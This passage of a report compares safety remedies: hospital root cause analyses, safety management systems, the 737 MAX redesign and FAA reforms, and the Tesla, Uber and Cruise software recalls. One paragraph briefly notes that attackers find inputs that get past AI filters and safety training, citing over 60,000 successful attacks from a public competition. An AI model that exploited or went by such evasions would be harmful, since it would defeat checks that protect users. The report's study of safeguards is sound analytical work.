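Kwok and colleagues found that most recommendations in Hong Kong's public hospitals were weak, and 61% were for training and education. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, 2018) found a somewhat better mix in the Australian state of Victoria, although 72% of analyses there contained no strong recommendation. Liberati and colleagues studied hospital teams that searched for hazards without waiting for an incident, and found that the teams' plans were just as heavily administrative. The table treats the study's three categories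 (substitution, engineering and administrative) as strong, medium and weak respectively.

| Study | Actions graded | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 760 recommendations from 214 analyses | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Liberati and colleagues | 42 planned measures at four hospitals | 2% | 14% | 83% |

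These figures describe what hospitals proposed, and the grades are based on the assumption that strong actions work better. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence on recurrence. It covers 302 analyses from one large US teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008, of which 106 proposed solutions. The most common solutions were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reminders of existing policy (15.2%). In one case, surgeons had left a sponge inside a patient. The review team concluded that the sponge-counting policy was effective, attributed the event partly to human error, and proposed re-emphasizing the policy at staff meetings. Surgical teams continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the period, although the hospital analyzed each case.

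Kellogg and colleagues suggest that weak solutions explain the repeats. This is plausible, but they did not compare the hospital with others that took stronger action. The hospital also performed 35,000 operations a year, so some repeats were likely even if the rate had fallen.

Mills, Neily and colleagues (2008), in *Effective interventions and implementation strategies to reduce adverse drug events*, compared different kinds of action. They coded 993 actions that VA hospitals planned after medication errors and near misses, then interviewed patient safety managers about the results. The hospitals had fully carried out 560 of these actions and measured their effects. Better equipment or computers correlated with reports of improvement (0.10), as did alerts and forcing functions in the ordering of medicines (0.10). Training correlated with fewer reports that things were "much better" (−0.12).

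The correlations are in the direction the hierarchy implies, but they are very small. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings. The ratings also came from the hospitals' own safety managers, and hospitals may have chosen training for the problems that were hardest to fix. Changes to bedside care had the same correlation as new equipment (0.10), although many such changes would count as administrative.

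Other hospital studies do little to settle the matter. *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (2022), published on the US government patient safety website AHRQ PSNet, summarizes a review of ten retrospective studies at VA facilities. All ten reported improvements after hospitals acted on the recommendations, but the studies measured effectiveness in different ways, and regression to the mean could account for some of the improvement. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on hospital investigations, found no study with comprehensive data on recurrence.

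### Objections and replies

The hospital evidence is too limited to show that strong actions prevent more repeats than weak ones, so the case for the hierarchy rests mainly on the workplace trials and on the argument that people make mistakes. That is enough to justify using the hierarchy as a starting assumption, which an organization should drop if its own measurements contradict it. The hierarchy also has no obvious replacement. *Prioritising recommendations following analyses of adverse events in healthcare* (Bos, van der Laan and Dongelmans, 2020) found 11 methods for choosing among recommendations, none of which met all of the paper's criteria.

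Liberati and colleagues argue that the hierarchy's categories are too crude. A lecture and a realistic group simulation both count as training, though their effects may differ greatly. The hierarchy also doesn't account for how well a measure fits the problem. If doctors misread an AI system's risk score because nobody explained it to them, teaching them may help more than changing the software. How hard a measure is to implement matters too, and Mills and colleagues found that changes to equipment and computers were the hardest.

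These are good reasons not to pick the highest-ranked measure automatically. The hierarchy is easier to defend as an order for considering options. A company would first ask whether it can stop the use or remove the permission, and would settle for a policy or a warning only if it had a reason to reject the stronger measures. Liberati and colleagues themselves accept that the hierarchy may be useful for structured brainstorming.

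Learned barriers raise a problem specific to AI. An inspector can see which part of a saw blade a metal guard covers, but nobody can list in advance every input that will get past a learned filter or a model's safety training. Attackers look for such inputs, and Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. Organizations can respond by judging a learned barrier on its measured failure rate, whatever its category, and by adding a hard-coded limit where a single failure would be severe. Even an imperfect filter may outperform a human reviewer who has to check thousands of outputs a day.

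Engineered controls also need upkeep. Ziosi and colleagues warn that guardrails and monitoring can become outdated as models, users and uses change, and then miss harmful behavior or block legitimate work. Someone with the authority to correct the guardrails therefore has to retest them after each major change, which is itself an administrative control. Even so, NIOSH finds that workplace engineering controls tend to cost less to run over time than rules or protective equipment, especially when they protect many workers. Software controls probably have the same advantage, since one team can maintain a filter for all its users.

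## Safety management systems and the repair of the Boeing 737 MAX

Someone has to choose rules, training and engineered barriers, check that they work, and replace them when they do not. Airlines and other high-risk businesses organize this work through a safety management system. On its page *Safety Management System (SMS)*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides such a system into four parts: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion.

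### One hazard report, step by step

Suppose an airline mechanic installs a secondhand angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane near an aircraft's nose that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to its papers, a repair shop has tested the sensor, but it reads 20 degrees too high. The mechanic replaces it with a good one, which fixes the problem on that aircraft, and then files a hazard report.

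1. Policy determines what happens to the report. Senior managers have already named an executive who answers for safety, promised not to punish people for honest reports, and given the safety manager the power to take parts out of use.
2. Risk management starts with two questions: what could a false reading cause, and how likely is it? The safety manager checks the storeroom and finds six more sensors from the same repair shop, two of them faulty. The manager quarantines all six and introduces a test after every installation, without which nobody may release the aircraft.
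3. Assurance means finding out whether the new control works. An auditor compares the maintenance records with the log in the test equipment and watches some installations. If mechanics are testing only 70% of sensors, the manager reopens the case.
4. Promotion spreads the lesson. The airline explains the fault to its mechanics and pilots, trains them in the new test, and tells the mechanic who filed the report what it changed.

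A company could handle a chatbot's wrong answer in the same way, with a set of test questions instead of the sensor test. In either case, an organization with a safety management system goes beyond an ordinary repair by looking for the same fault elsewhere and later checking its own fix.

### Why reporting depends on protection from punishment

None of this happens unless the mechanic files the report. The person who knows most about a hazard is often someone who made a mistake. If the mechanic had already released an aircraft without testing its sensor, an honest report would mean admitting that mistake. Reporting would hurt the mechanic and mostly benefit passengers on other aircraft.

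US aviation deals with this through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Safety specialists call this a "just culture", in which people can safely admit honest mistakes but still answer for recklessness.

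At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can also discourage them from reporting accidents. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described surgical students who trained with an AI system that recorded their errors. The students were so afraid of making a recorded mistake that they performed unnaturally, which made the training less effective. An organization that logs every interaction between its staff and an AI system could have the same problem if managers use the logs to judge individuals.

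### Evidence on safety management systems

Regulators adopted safety management systems before researchers had tested them. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012) traces them to the 1970s, when the UK began to make employers responsible for managing their own risks. Companies wanted to know how to comply, so regulators collected activities that looked like good practice.

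Thomas searched seven databases and found 2,009 articles, of which 37 were relevant. Only one was a randomized trial, and it did not measure safety outcomes. Fourteen studies were about rare catastrophes, such as plane crashes or explosions at chemical plants, and the other 23 were about ordinary workplace injuries. None came from the rail industry and only three from aviation.

Eighteen of the studies relied entirely on surveys. This is a serious weakness because an employee who likes the managers may rate both the safety system and the company's safety record highly. The two ratings will then be correlated even if the system does not improve safety.

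The other 19 studies used objective measures, and most of those on workplace injuries found benefits. In two of them, companies with certified systems had significantly lower accident rates. The parts of a system linked to the benefit differed between studies. In one on construction, they were investigations, audits, management of subcontractors and safety incentives. In another, on US manufacturing, they were finding hazards, tracking efforts to control them, and health promotion.

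The results for catastrophes were less encouraging. In a European study, scores on a standard safety audit did not predict injuries or leaks of dangerous substances. A US study found no real relationship between everyday safety performance and rare disasters. A company with few minor accidents may therefore still be at high risk of a major one.

Thomas concludes that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents, but that even the most recent research doesn't adequately show how effective they are. He mentions the familiar argument that nobody needs a randomized trial to know that parachutes work. That argument has some force for single steps, such as quarantining a faulty sensor, but less for a whole system, because a parachute's effect is immediate and obvious, while a safety management system contains a dozen or more activities, any of which might be useless.

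Later research has better data. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government injury data to study US workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, an international safety management standard. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, so the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared the changes over time. They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. But matching only accounts for differences that appear in the data. A company that seeks certification because it has just hired a more careful manager might have improved anyway.

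Between 2008 and 2012, every Dutch hospital had to introduce a certified safety management system and work on ten specific problems, such as medication errors. *The implementation of Safety Management Systems in healthcare* (Zhelev, de Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of patients who suffered preventable harm fell 45%, from 2.9% to 1.6%. After researchers corrected for changes in patient mix and for similarities among patients in the same hospital, the drop was 30%, from 2.0% to 1.4%, and no longer statistically significant. Measurements in 2015–16 and 2019 showed no further fall. Zhelev and colleagues think the program improved some aspects of safety, but they cannot easily separate the management system's effect from that of the work on the ten problems.

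Evaluations of workplace safety training rarely measure harm. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), which summarizes 53 research reviews, reports that only three of 90 such evaluations measured accident or injury rates. The others measured outcomes such as knowledge or attitudes. An AI company that measures its safety program by how many employees have completed a course similarly lacks evidence that the program prevents incidents.

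### Evidence on inspections

Government inspections are a different organizational measure, with stronger evidence. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that inspectors had not visited, using data from 1996 to 2006. Injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The study found no effect on sales, employment or firm survival.

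Despite the title, the comparison was only partly random. The researchers did not know which workplaces were in the pool but not selected, so they had to build their own comparison group. In its review of the study, the US Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence as moderate. It also notes that the two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections, which makes it likely that the inspections caused at least part of the fall.

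The same three researchers later studied a federal program that used a lottery to select workplaces for inspection from 13,251 with high injury rates. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, with a p-value of 0.07, just short of statistical significance. About 20% of the selected workplaces were never inspected and 24% of the others were inspected in the following three years, which weakened the test.

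The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger estimate of 2.4 serious injuries prevented per inspection over five years, a 9% reduction. Arnold Ventures reports 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection over four years, without adjusting for inspections in the comparison group. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, so each serious injury prevented cost it roughly $1,400 to $4,300, excluding employers' spending. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

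These inspectors could impose fines, and they looked for hazards that specialists already knew how to recognize. An AI regulator may also be able to impose fines, but it often has to look for hazards that specialists don't yet know how to recognize.

### The surgical checklist

Hospitals introduced the surgical checklist in thousands of operating rooms, with very different results. The World Health Organization (WHO) designed a 19-item list for surgical teams to go through aloud, with items such as confirming the patient's identity. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reports on a pilot in eight hospitals in eight countries, with 3,733 patients before the checklist and 3,955 afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The pilot had no comparison hospitals, so other changes at the time could have contributed.

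A much larger test followed in Ontario, where hospitals adopted checklists within about two years of one another. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared over 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after adoption. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

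That doesn't prove the checklist had no effect. A real fall of 0.06 percentage points would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the patients in the second period. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which allows for a useful benefit but rules out anything close to the halving in the pilot. Ontario's patients also had a lower risk of death to begin with, and 61% did not stay in the hospital overnight.

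Other studies fall between these two. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a Scottish study in which surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety program, so other parts of the program may explain some of the decline. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* describes a trial in two Norwegian hospitals that introduced the checklist in five specialties in random order. Complications fell, but the researchers excluded the 25.6% of operations in which staff had not followed the checklist. Those may have been the more difficult operations, in which case excluding them made the checklist look more effective than it was.

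### Working systems and paperwork

One possible explanation for the Ontario result is that surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals there had to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and nearly all the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that an editorial on the study doubted such figures.

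Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating room with the patients' electronic records. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% on video. The researchers counted an item on video only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the others silently. Still, staff are supposed to say the items aloud, and they knew about the cameras.

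A gap of this size would badly distort an estimate of how many errors a check catches. Suppose a check stops 60% of errors whenever staff carry it out. A manager who trusts the records would expect it to stop 53% of all errors, but at the rate seen on video it would stop only 28%. Of 500 errors, 359 would cause harm instead of the expected 233.

An organization can avoid this mistake by observing work directly and planting known errors to see who finds them. It also needs people with the authority to act on the findings. Many of the survey studies in Thomas's review pointed to management commitment and communication about safety. A Dutch study in the review found more success where line managers and shop-floor workers talked constructively about safety and where the company monitored its performance and learned from it.

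Copying another industry's system does not provide any of this. In *Safety management systems*, NHS England tells hospitals not to import such systems unchanged, and to test any new arrangement with the staff who will run it. Aviation, where these systems are most established, still has trouble with them. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau began its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* after several investigations found significant problems in how airlines used them.

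### How MCAS contributed to two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX is an unusually well-documented case in which a manufacturer changed a system and lawmakers changed the organizations responsible for it. The system, an automatic flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional software with fixed rules, not AI, so engineers could work out exactly how it would respond to a given input.

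Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward. This tended to push the nose up at steep angles. MCAS compensated by automatically moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The original version of MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again about five seconds after they released the switches. Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the 0.6 degrees Boeing had planned.

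Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds, and it left MCAS out of their manuals. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that the successful use of a similar system on its KC-46 military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated one of the aircraft's sensors by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crash. The day before, another crew had experienced the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric control of the stabilizer, and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log left out this step and a continuous stall warning, so the mechanics lacked information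 that could have helped them find the cause.

The first remedy was an FAA order on November 7 that airlines remind pilots of the procedure for recognizing and stopping unwanted movement of the stabilizer. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. In an internal analysis in December, the FAA estimated that without a software fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off electric control of the stabilizer as instructed, but could not move it by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS acted again.

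The second crash was a recurrence in the strict sense because it came four months after a remedy. The FAA's analysis shows why catching almost every failure may not be enough when a single missed one kills everyone on board. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months.

### What Boeing changed in the aircraft

The redesign dealt with each step that had led from a bad sensor to a crash.

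| Feature | Original aircraft | Redesigned aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS acted on one sensor | The software compares both sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much |
| Number of activations | MCAS could act repeatedly on the same false reading | MCAS acts once each time the angle becomes too steep |
| Authority | Repeated activations could overpower the pilots | Pilots can always counter MCAS by pulling back on the control column |
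| Pilot training | A short computer course that did not mention MCAS | Simulator training that covers MCAS and related failures |

The first three changes are engineered limits and the fourth is an administrative measure. The engineered limits back each other up. If both sensors gave the same false reading, the comparison would not detect it, but MCAS would still act only once and the pilots could still overcome it. When the sensors disagree, MCAS shuts off. The FAA accepted this because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS.

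Developers can put similar limits around a learned model. For example, they could require a coding agent to get two independent confirmations that a database is a test copy before deleting it, allow it only one attempt, and let it work only on data that staff can restore.

### Changes to the FAA's oversight of Boeing

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees carry out part of its certification work. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff supervised about 1,500 such employees. These employees had a conflict of interest because they checked designs for the government while working for the company that wanted approval. Congressional investigators found that some of them knew about a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, with results the pilot called catastrophic, but none of them told the FAA.

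In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept the delegation of certification work but changed the terms:

- The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf at makers of large aircraft.
- Managers who put improper pressure on those employees face civil penalties.
- Manufacturers have to tell the FAA about systems that can control the flight path without a command from the pilot.
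- The FAA has to review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.
- Employees of manufacturers have legal protection if they report safety violations.

The Act also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which airlines already had to have. The FAA issued the rule in April 2024, and it covers companies that both design and build an aircraft, engine or propeller. *Part 5 Overview* (Eick, 2024), an FAA presentation on the rule, explains that each company submits a plan showing how it complies or when it expects to. The FAA then checks the company against the rule itself, not just the plan.

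In June 2026 the FAA was still advising companies covered by the rule on how much time they had to comply, so the requirement is too new to judge by accident rates. Meanwhile, the FAA has begun to return some certification work to Boeing. It took over the final safety approval of each new MAX in 2019, and in September 2025 it let Boeing issue these approvals again in alternate weeks.

### The door-plug failure

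On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. All 177 people on board survived, with a few minor injuries.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair nearby rivets and had not put the bolts back. Boeing's procedures required a record whenever workers removed such a part, but nobody had created the record, which would have triggered an inspection. The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticized the FAA, whose inspections had not led Boeing to correct its repeated failures to follow the procedure for removing parts.

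Boeing had a voluntary safety management system at the time, but the NTSB judged it inadequate and found that it had not identified and reduced risks in advance. An expert panel appointed under the 2020 Act, which had begun its work before the accident, reached a similar conclusion in February 2024. Although Boeing had all the documents of a safety management system, the panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety, confusion among employees about their role in the system, and doubts about whether people could report problems without retaliation.

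The door plug had nothing to do with MCAS, so its failure was not a recurrence of the earlier one. It is also not evidence against the rule for manufacturers, which the FAA had not yet issued. The reforms already in force dealt mainly with how the FAA certifies designs, whereas this was a production error. But the accident does show that three years of reform after the MCAS crashes had not given Boeing reliable control over its factory work. The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The limit gave Boeing a financial reason to improve its quality control, much as the tribunal's order gave Air Canada one on a far smaller scale.

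### Comparing the two remedies

The redesign has the clearer record, with no known crash involving MCAS since the MAX returned to service. Before the grounding, the fleet had two such crashes in a little over half a million flights, or roughly one in 300,000. By the rule of three, about 900,000 flights without another would bring the 95% upper bound on the rate of MCAS crashes down to its old level. Boeing had delivered more than a thousand MAX aircraft by 2023, and a thousand aircraft flying four times a day make nearly 1.5 million flights a year. The fleet has therefore flown several million flights without a known MCAS crash, enough to conclude that the risk of one has fallen substantially.

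The software's share of that fall is harder to determine, because pilots received new training at the same time and people across the industry now knew about MCAS. In the months between the two crashes, airlines had the emergency instructions but not the new software, and the failure happened again. This is only a rough comparison, because one crash is little evidence of how well the instructions worked, and simulator training is a stronger measure than a written reminder.

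The redesign also resulted partly from organizational action. Boeing had started on new software before the second crash, but regulators grounded the aircraft until they were satisfied and examined far more than the original MCAS proposal. Without that pressure, the fix might have come later or covered less.

Unlike the software fix, the organizational reforms were meant to prevent many kinds of design and reporting failures across all of a manufacturer's aircraft, and most of the accidents they might prevent would have nothing to do with MCAS. Counting only MCAS crashes would therefore miss most of their benefit, while counting every Boeing accident would include failures the software fix was not meant to prevent, such as the missing door-plug bolts. A fair test would need records from many manufacturers that adopted the reforms at different times, with enough accidents or near misses to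 compare. One aircraft type, with two crashes from one cause and a single door-plug failure, cannot provide that data.

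## Software recalls in driver assistance and self-driving cars

Carmakers can send a software fix to two million cars over the internet while people keep driving them, whereas regulators grounded the 737 MAX until Boeing had new software ready. In the US, an update that corrects a safety defect still counts as a recall, so the manufacturer has to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about the defect and how many cars it has repaired.

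### The defect in Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering. It is a "Level 2" system, which means the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting parked emergency vehicles. The agency eventually found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes since carmaker*). NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the investigation's closing analysis, describes many drivers who were not watching the road. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact.

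On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot because the system's controls, meaning the alerts, checks and limits that keep a driver involved, might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla did not describe the defect as a fault in steering or braking. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy.

| Problem | Change in the software | Limitation |
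|---|---|---|
| A driver who nudged the wheel could switch off the steering but not the cruise control, and fail to notice | An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever; a nudge then switches off both, and the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road |
| Drivers could use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Autopilot still works on these roads |
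| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot was on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later altered the sensitivity of these checks |
| Drivers lost attention during a trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot | Takes effect only after repeated lapses |
| Drivers missed the alerts | Larger text, higher on the center screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

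All five changes are model fixes, but only the suspension works even if the driver ignores the alerts, because a suspended driver cannot turn on Autopilot.

### Results of the Autopilot update

Tesla delivered the update quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records 1,821,966 updated cars in the first quarterly figures, submitted in May 2024. By January 2026 the count was 2,007,492, or 98.8% of the recalled cars. That figure overstates how many cars have the full remedy, because the one-pull option counts as delivered even if the driver never switches it on. NHTSA's testers also found that a driver could change the setting while the car was moving.

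Evidence on behavior is less favorable. NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera obscured, before and after the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began. Drivers who cover the camera are presumably among those who most need a warning. The test does not show how the new software performs when the camera has a clear view.

By spring 2024, NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in updated cars. They fall into the same three types as the 467 earlier ones.

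| Type of crash | Before the recall | In updated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The 20 crashes after the update show that it did not eliminate the problem. It is unclear whether crashes became rarer, because the two columns cover different lengths of time and neither includes miles driven. The mix of crash types is almost identical in both columns, so there is no sign that the remedy worked better against one type than another, but with only 20 crashes the similarity could be due to chance.

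On April 25, 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the opening document of query RQ24009, lists the crashes, the tests and the optional setting as reasons. The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had released two related updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one to reduce collisions in turn lanes. These updates would make it harder to credit any later improvement to the recall. No closing report had appeared by early December 2026, so the query still seems to be open more than two and a half years after it began.

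NHTSA told Tesla to supply the miles driven on Autopilot each week, separately for cars with and without the update. About 209,000 cars still lacked the update in the first quarterly figures, so for a few months they formed a comparison group on the same roads in the same weather. Owners who were slow to update may have driven differently, but even a rough comparison would be more informative than the crash count alone.

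### The 2026 crash figures

Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, the highest monthly total so far according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). Four of these crashes killed a total of seven people. The monthly figure does not show that the 2023 recall failed.

The count of 236 crashes combines Autopilot with Full Self-Driving, a Tesla system that also steers through intersections and city streets but still requires driver supervision. Manufacturers have to report serious crashes in which any Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact, and Tesla redacts the software version. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) therefore could not separate the two systems, but considers Full Self-Driving the likely cause of the rise, partly because Tesla has stopped putting Autopilot in new cars. The recall query excludes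 Full Self-Driving, so an unknown and possibly large share of the 236 crashes did not involve the software under review.

The crash counts also do not account for miles driven. Reported crashes rose 73%, from 476 in the first half of 2025 to 826 in the first half of 2026. The crash rate would have fallen by 13% if miles driven with the systems on had doubled, but risen by 16% if those miles had increased by only 50%. Tesla does not publish auditable mileage for either system, and NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require it. Two US senators asked the agency to close this gap in a June 2026 letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

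Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles on Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, against one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. A year earlier, Tesla reported one crash per 7.08 million miles on Autopilot, so by its own count the rate got slightly worse. The comparison with driving without Autopilot is unfair because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. The senators' letter raises further objections to Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving, including that Tesla counts a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of it, and that a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

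Monthly crash trends are uncertain because some reports arrive late. Late reports added 139 crashes to the total for May 2026, bringing it to 207. In a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, NHTSA warned that limits in the data may have led to under-reporting.

### Driver responsibility and foreseeable misuse

Tesla holds the driver responsible. In its description of the remedy, quoted by the news site Teslarati, it threatens suspension for drivers who fail to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility". Tesla said in its recall filing that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. There is a reasonable case for holding drivers responsible, since they agree to supervise the car and had time to brake in many of the crashes. Constant warnings might also lead careful drivers to switch off a feature that helps them.

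NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design led to foreseeable misuse because it combined weak checks on drivers with few limits on where they could use it. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, designers should likewise account for misuse they can reasonably foresee. When dozens of drivers make the same mistake with the same product, the manufacturer can predict that others will make it too.

A court can accept both arguments. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, and 33% to Tesla. For preventing future crashes, however, NHTSA has the better argument, because Tesla can change two million cars at once, while retraining that many drivers is impossible.

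That argument makes the recall look weak. If drivers predictably stop paying attention once the car steers itself, more alerts will help only some of them. Missy Cummings told Krisher that no monitoring technology can force a person to pay attention. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University accused Tesla of trying to get away with "the least possible remedy". A stronger remedy would have blocked Autopilot outside the highways it was designed for, which is the approach Dobbe describes for the Williston crash. On many roads, drivers would have lost a feature they had paid for, but distracted drivers could no longer have misused it there.

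### Uber after the Tempe death

Uber's case was different because the inattentive driver was its own employee. On March 18, 2018, one of its test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian and delayed braking for one second after recognizing the emergency. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and inadequate safety culture. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and a few months before the crash it had cut its test crews from two people to one.

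Uber stopped all testing on public roads, then changed both the driving system and how it managed safety. Engineers removed the one-second delay, improved the detection of pedestrians and left the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched on. Managers put a second person back in each car, monitored crews for inattention, let staff report concerns anonymously and began to build a safety management system.

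Uber also replayed the sensor data from the Tempe crash through the new software, which identified the pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that the software would handle that crash better, though Uber's engineers knew exactly what they had to fix. There was no comparable test of the organizational changes.

Uber stopped the harm in 2018 by taking its cars off the road. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, at first on a short route at no more than 25 mph. No further deaths are known. However, its cars had driven about two million miles by the end of 2017, so by the rule of three it would have needed at least six million miles without a death to show that the risk of one had fallen. The restarted program was small, and Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to its competitor Aurora in December 2020.

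### Cruise after October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was already carrying passengers in driverless cars. On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, as it was programmed to do after such an impact. The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

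Cruise staff met regulators the next day and tried to show them a video of the crash, but did not tell them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on October 24, and two days later Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide.

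The software recall followed in November and covered 950 cars. The update made them stay still after a collision of this kind. Cruise estimated that, without it, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Confirming the fix on the road would therefore have taken at least 30 million miles without such a collision, several times the fleet's driverless mileage.

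Cruise also replaced its leaders. The chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine other senior people, and in 2024 it hired a chief safety officer. Its cars returned to a few cities that year with people behind the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing its cost and growing competition. Cruise never resumed its driverless passenger service, so neither the software nor the new management was properly tested. Its failure to inform regulators helped turn a fault that engineers repaired within weeks into a shutdown lasting more than a year, although it did not cause the dragging.

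### Waymo and the school buses

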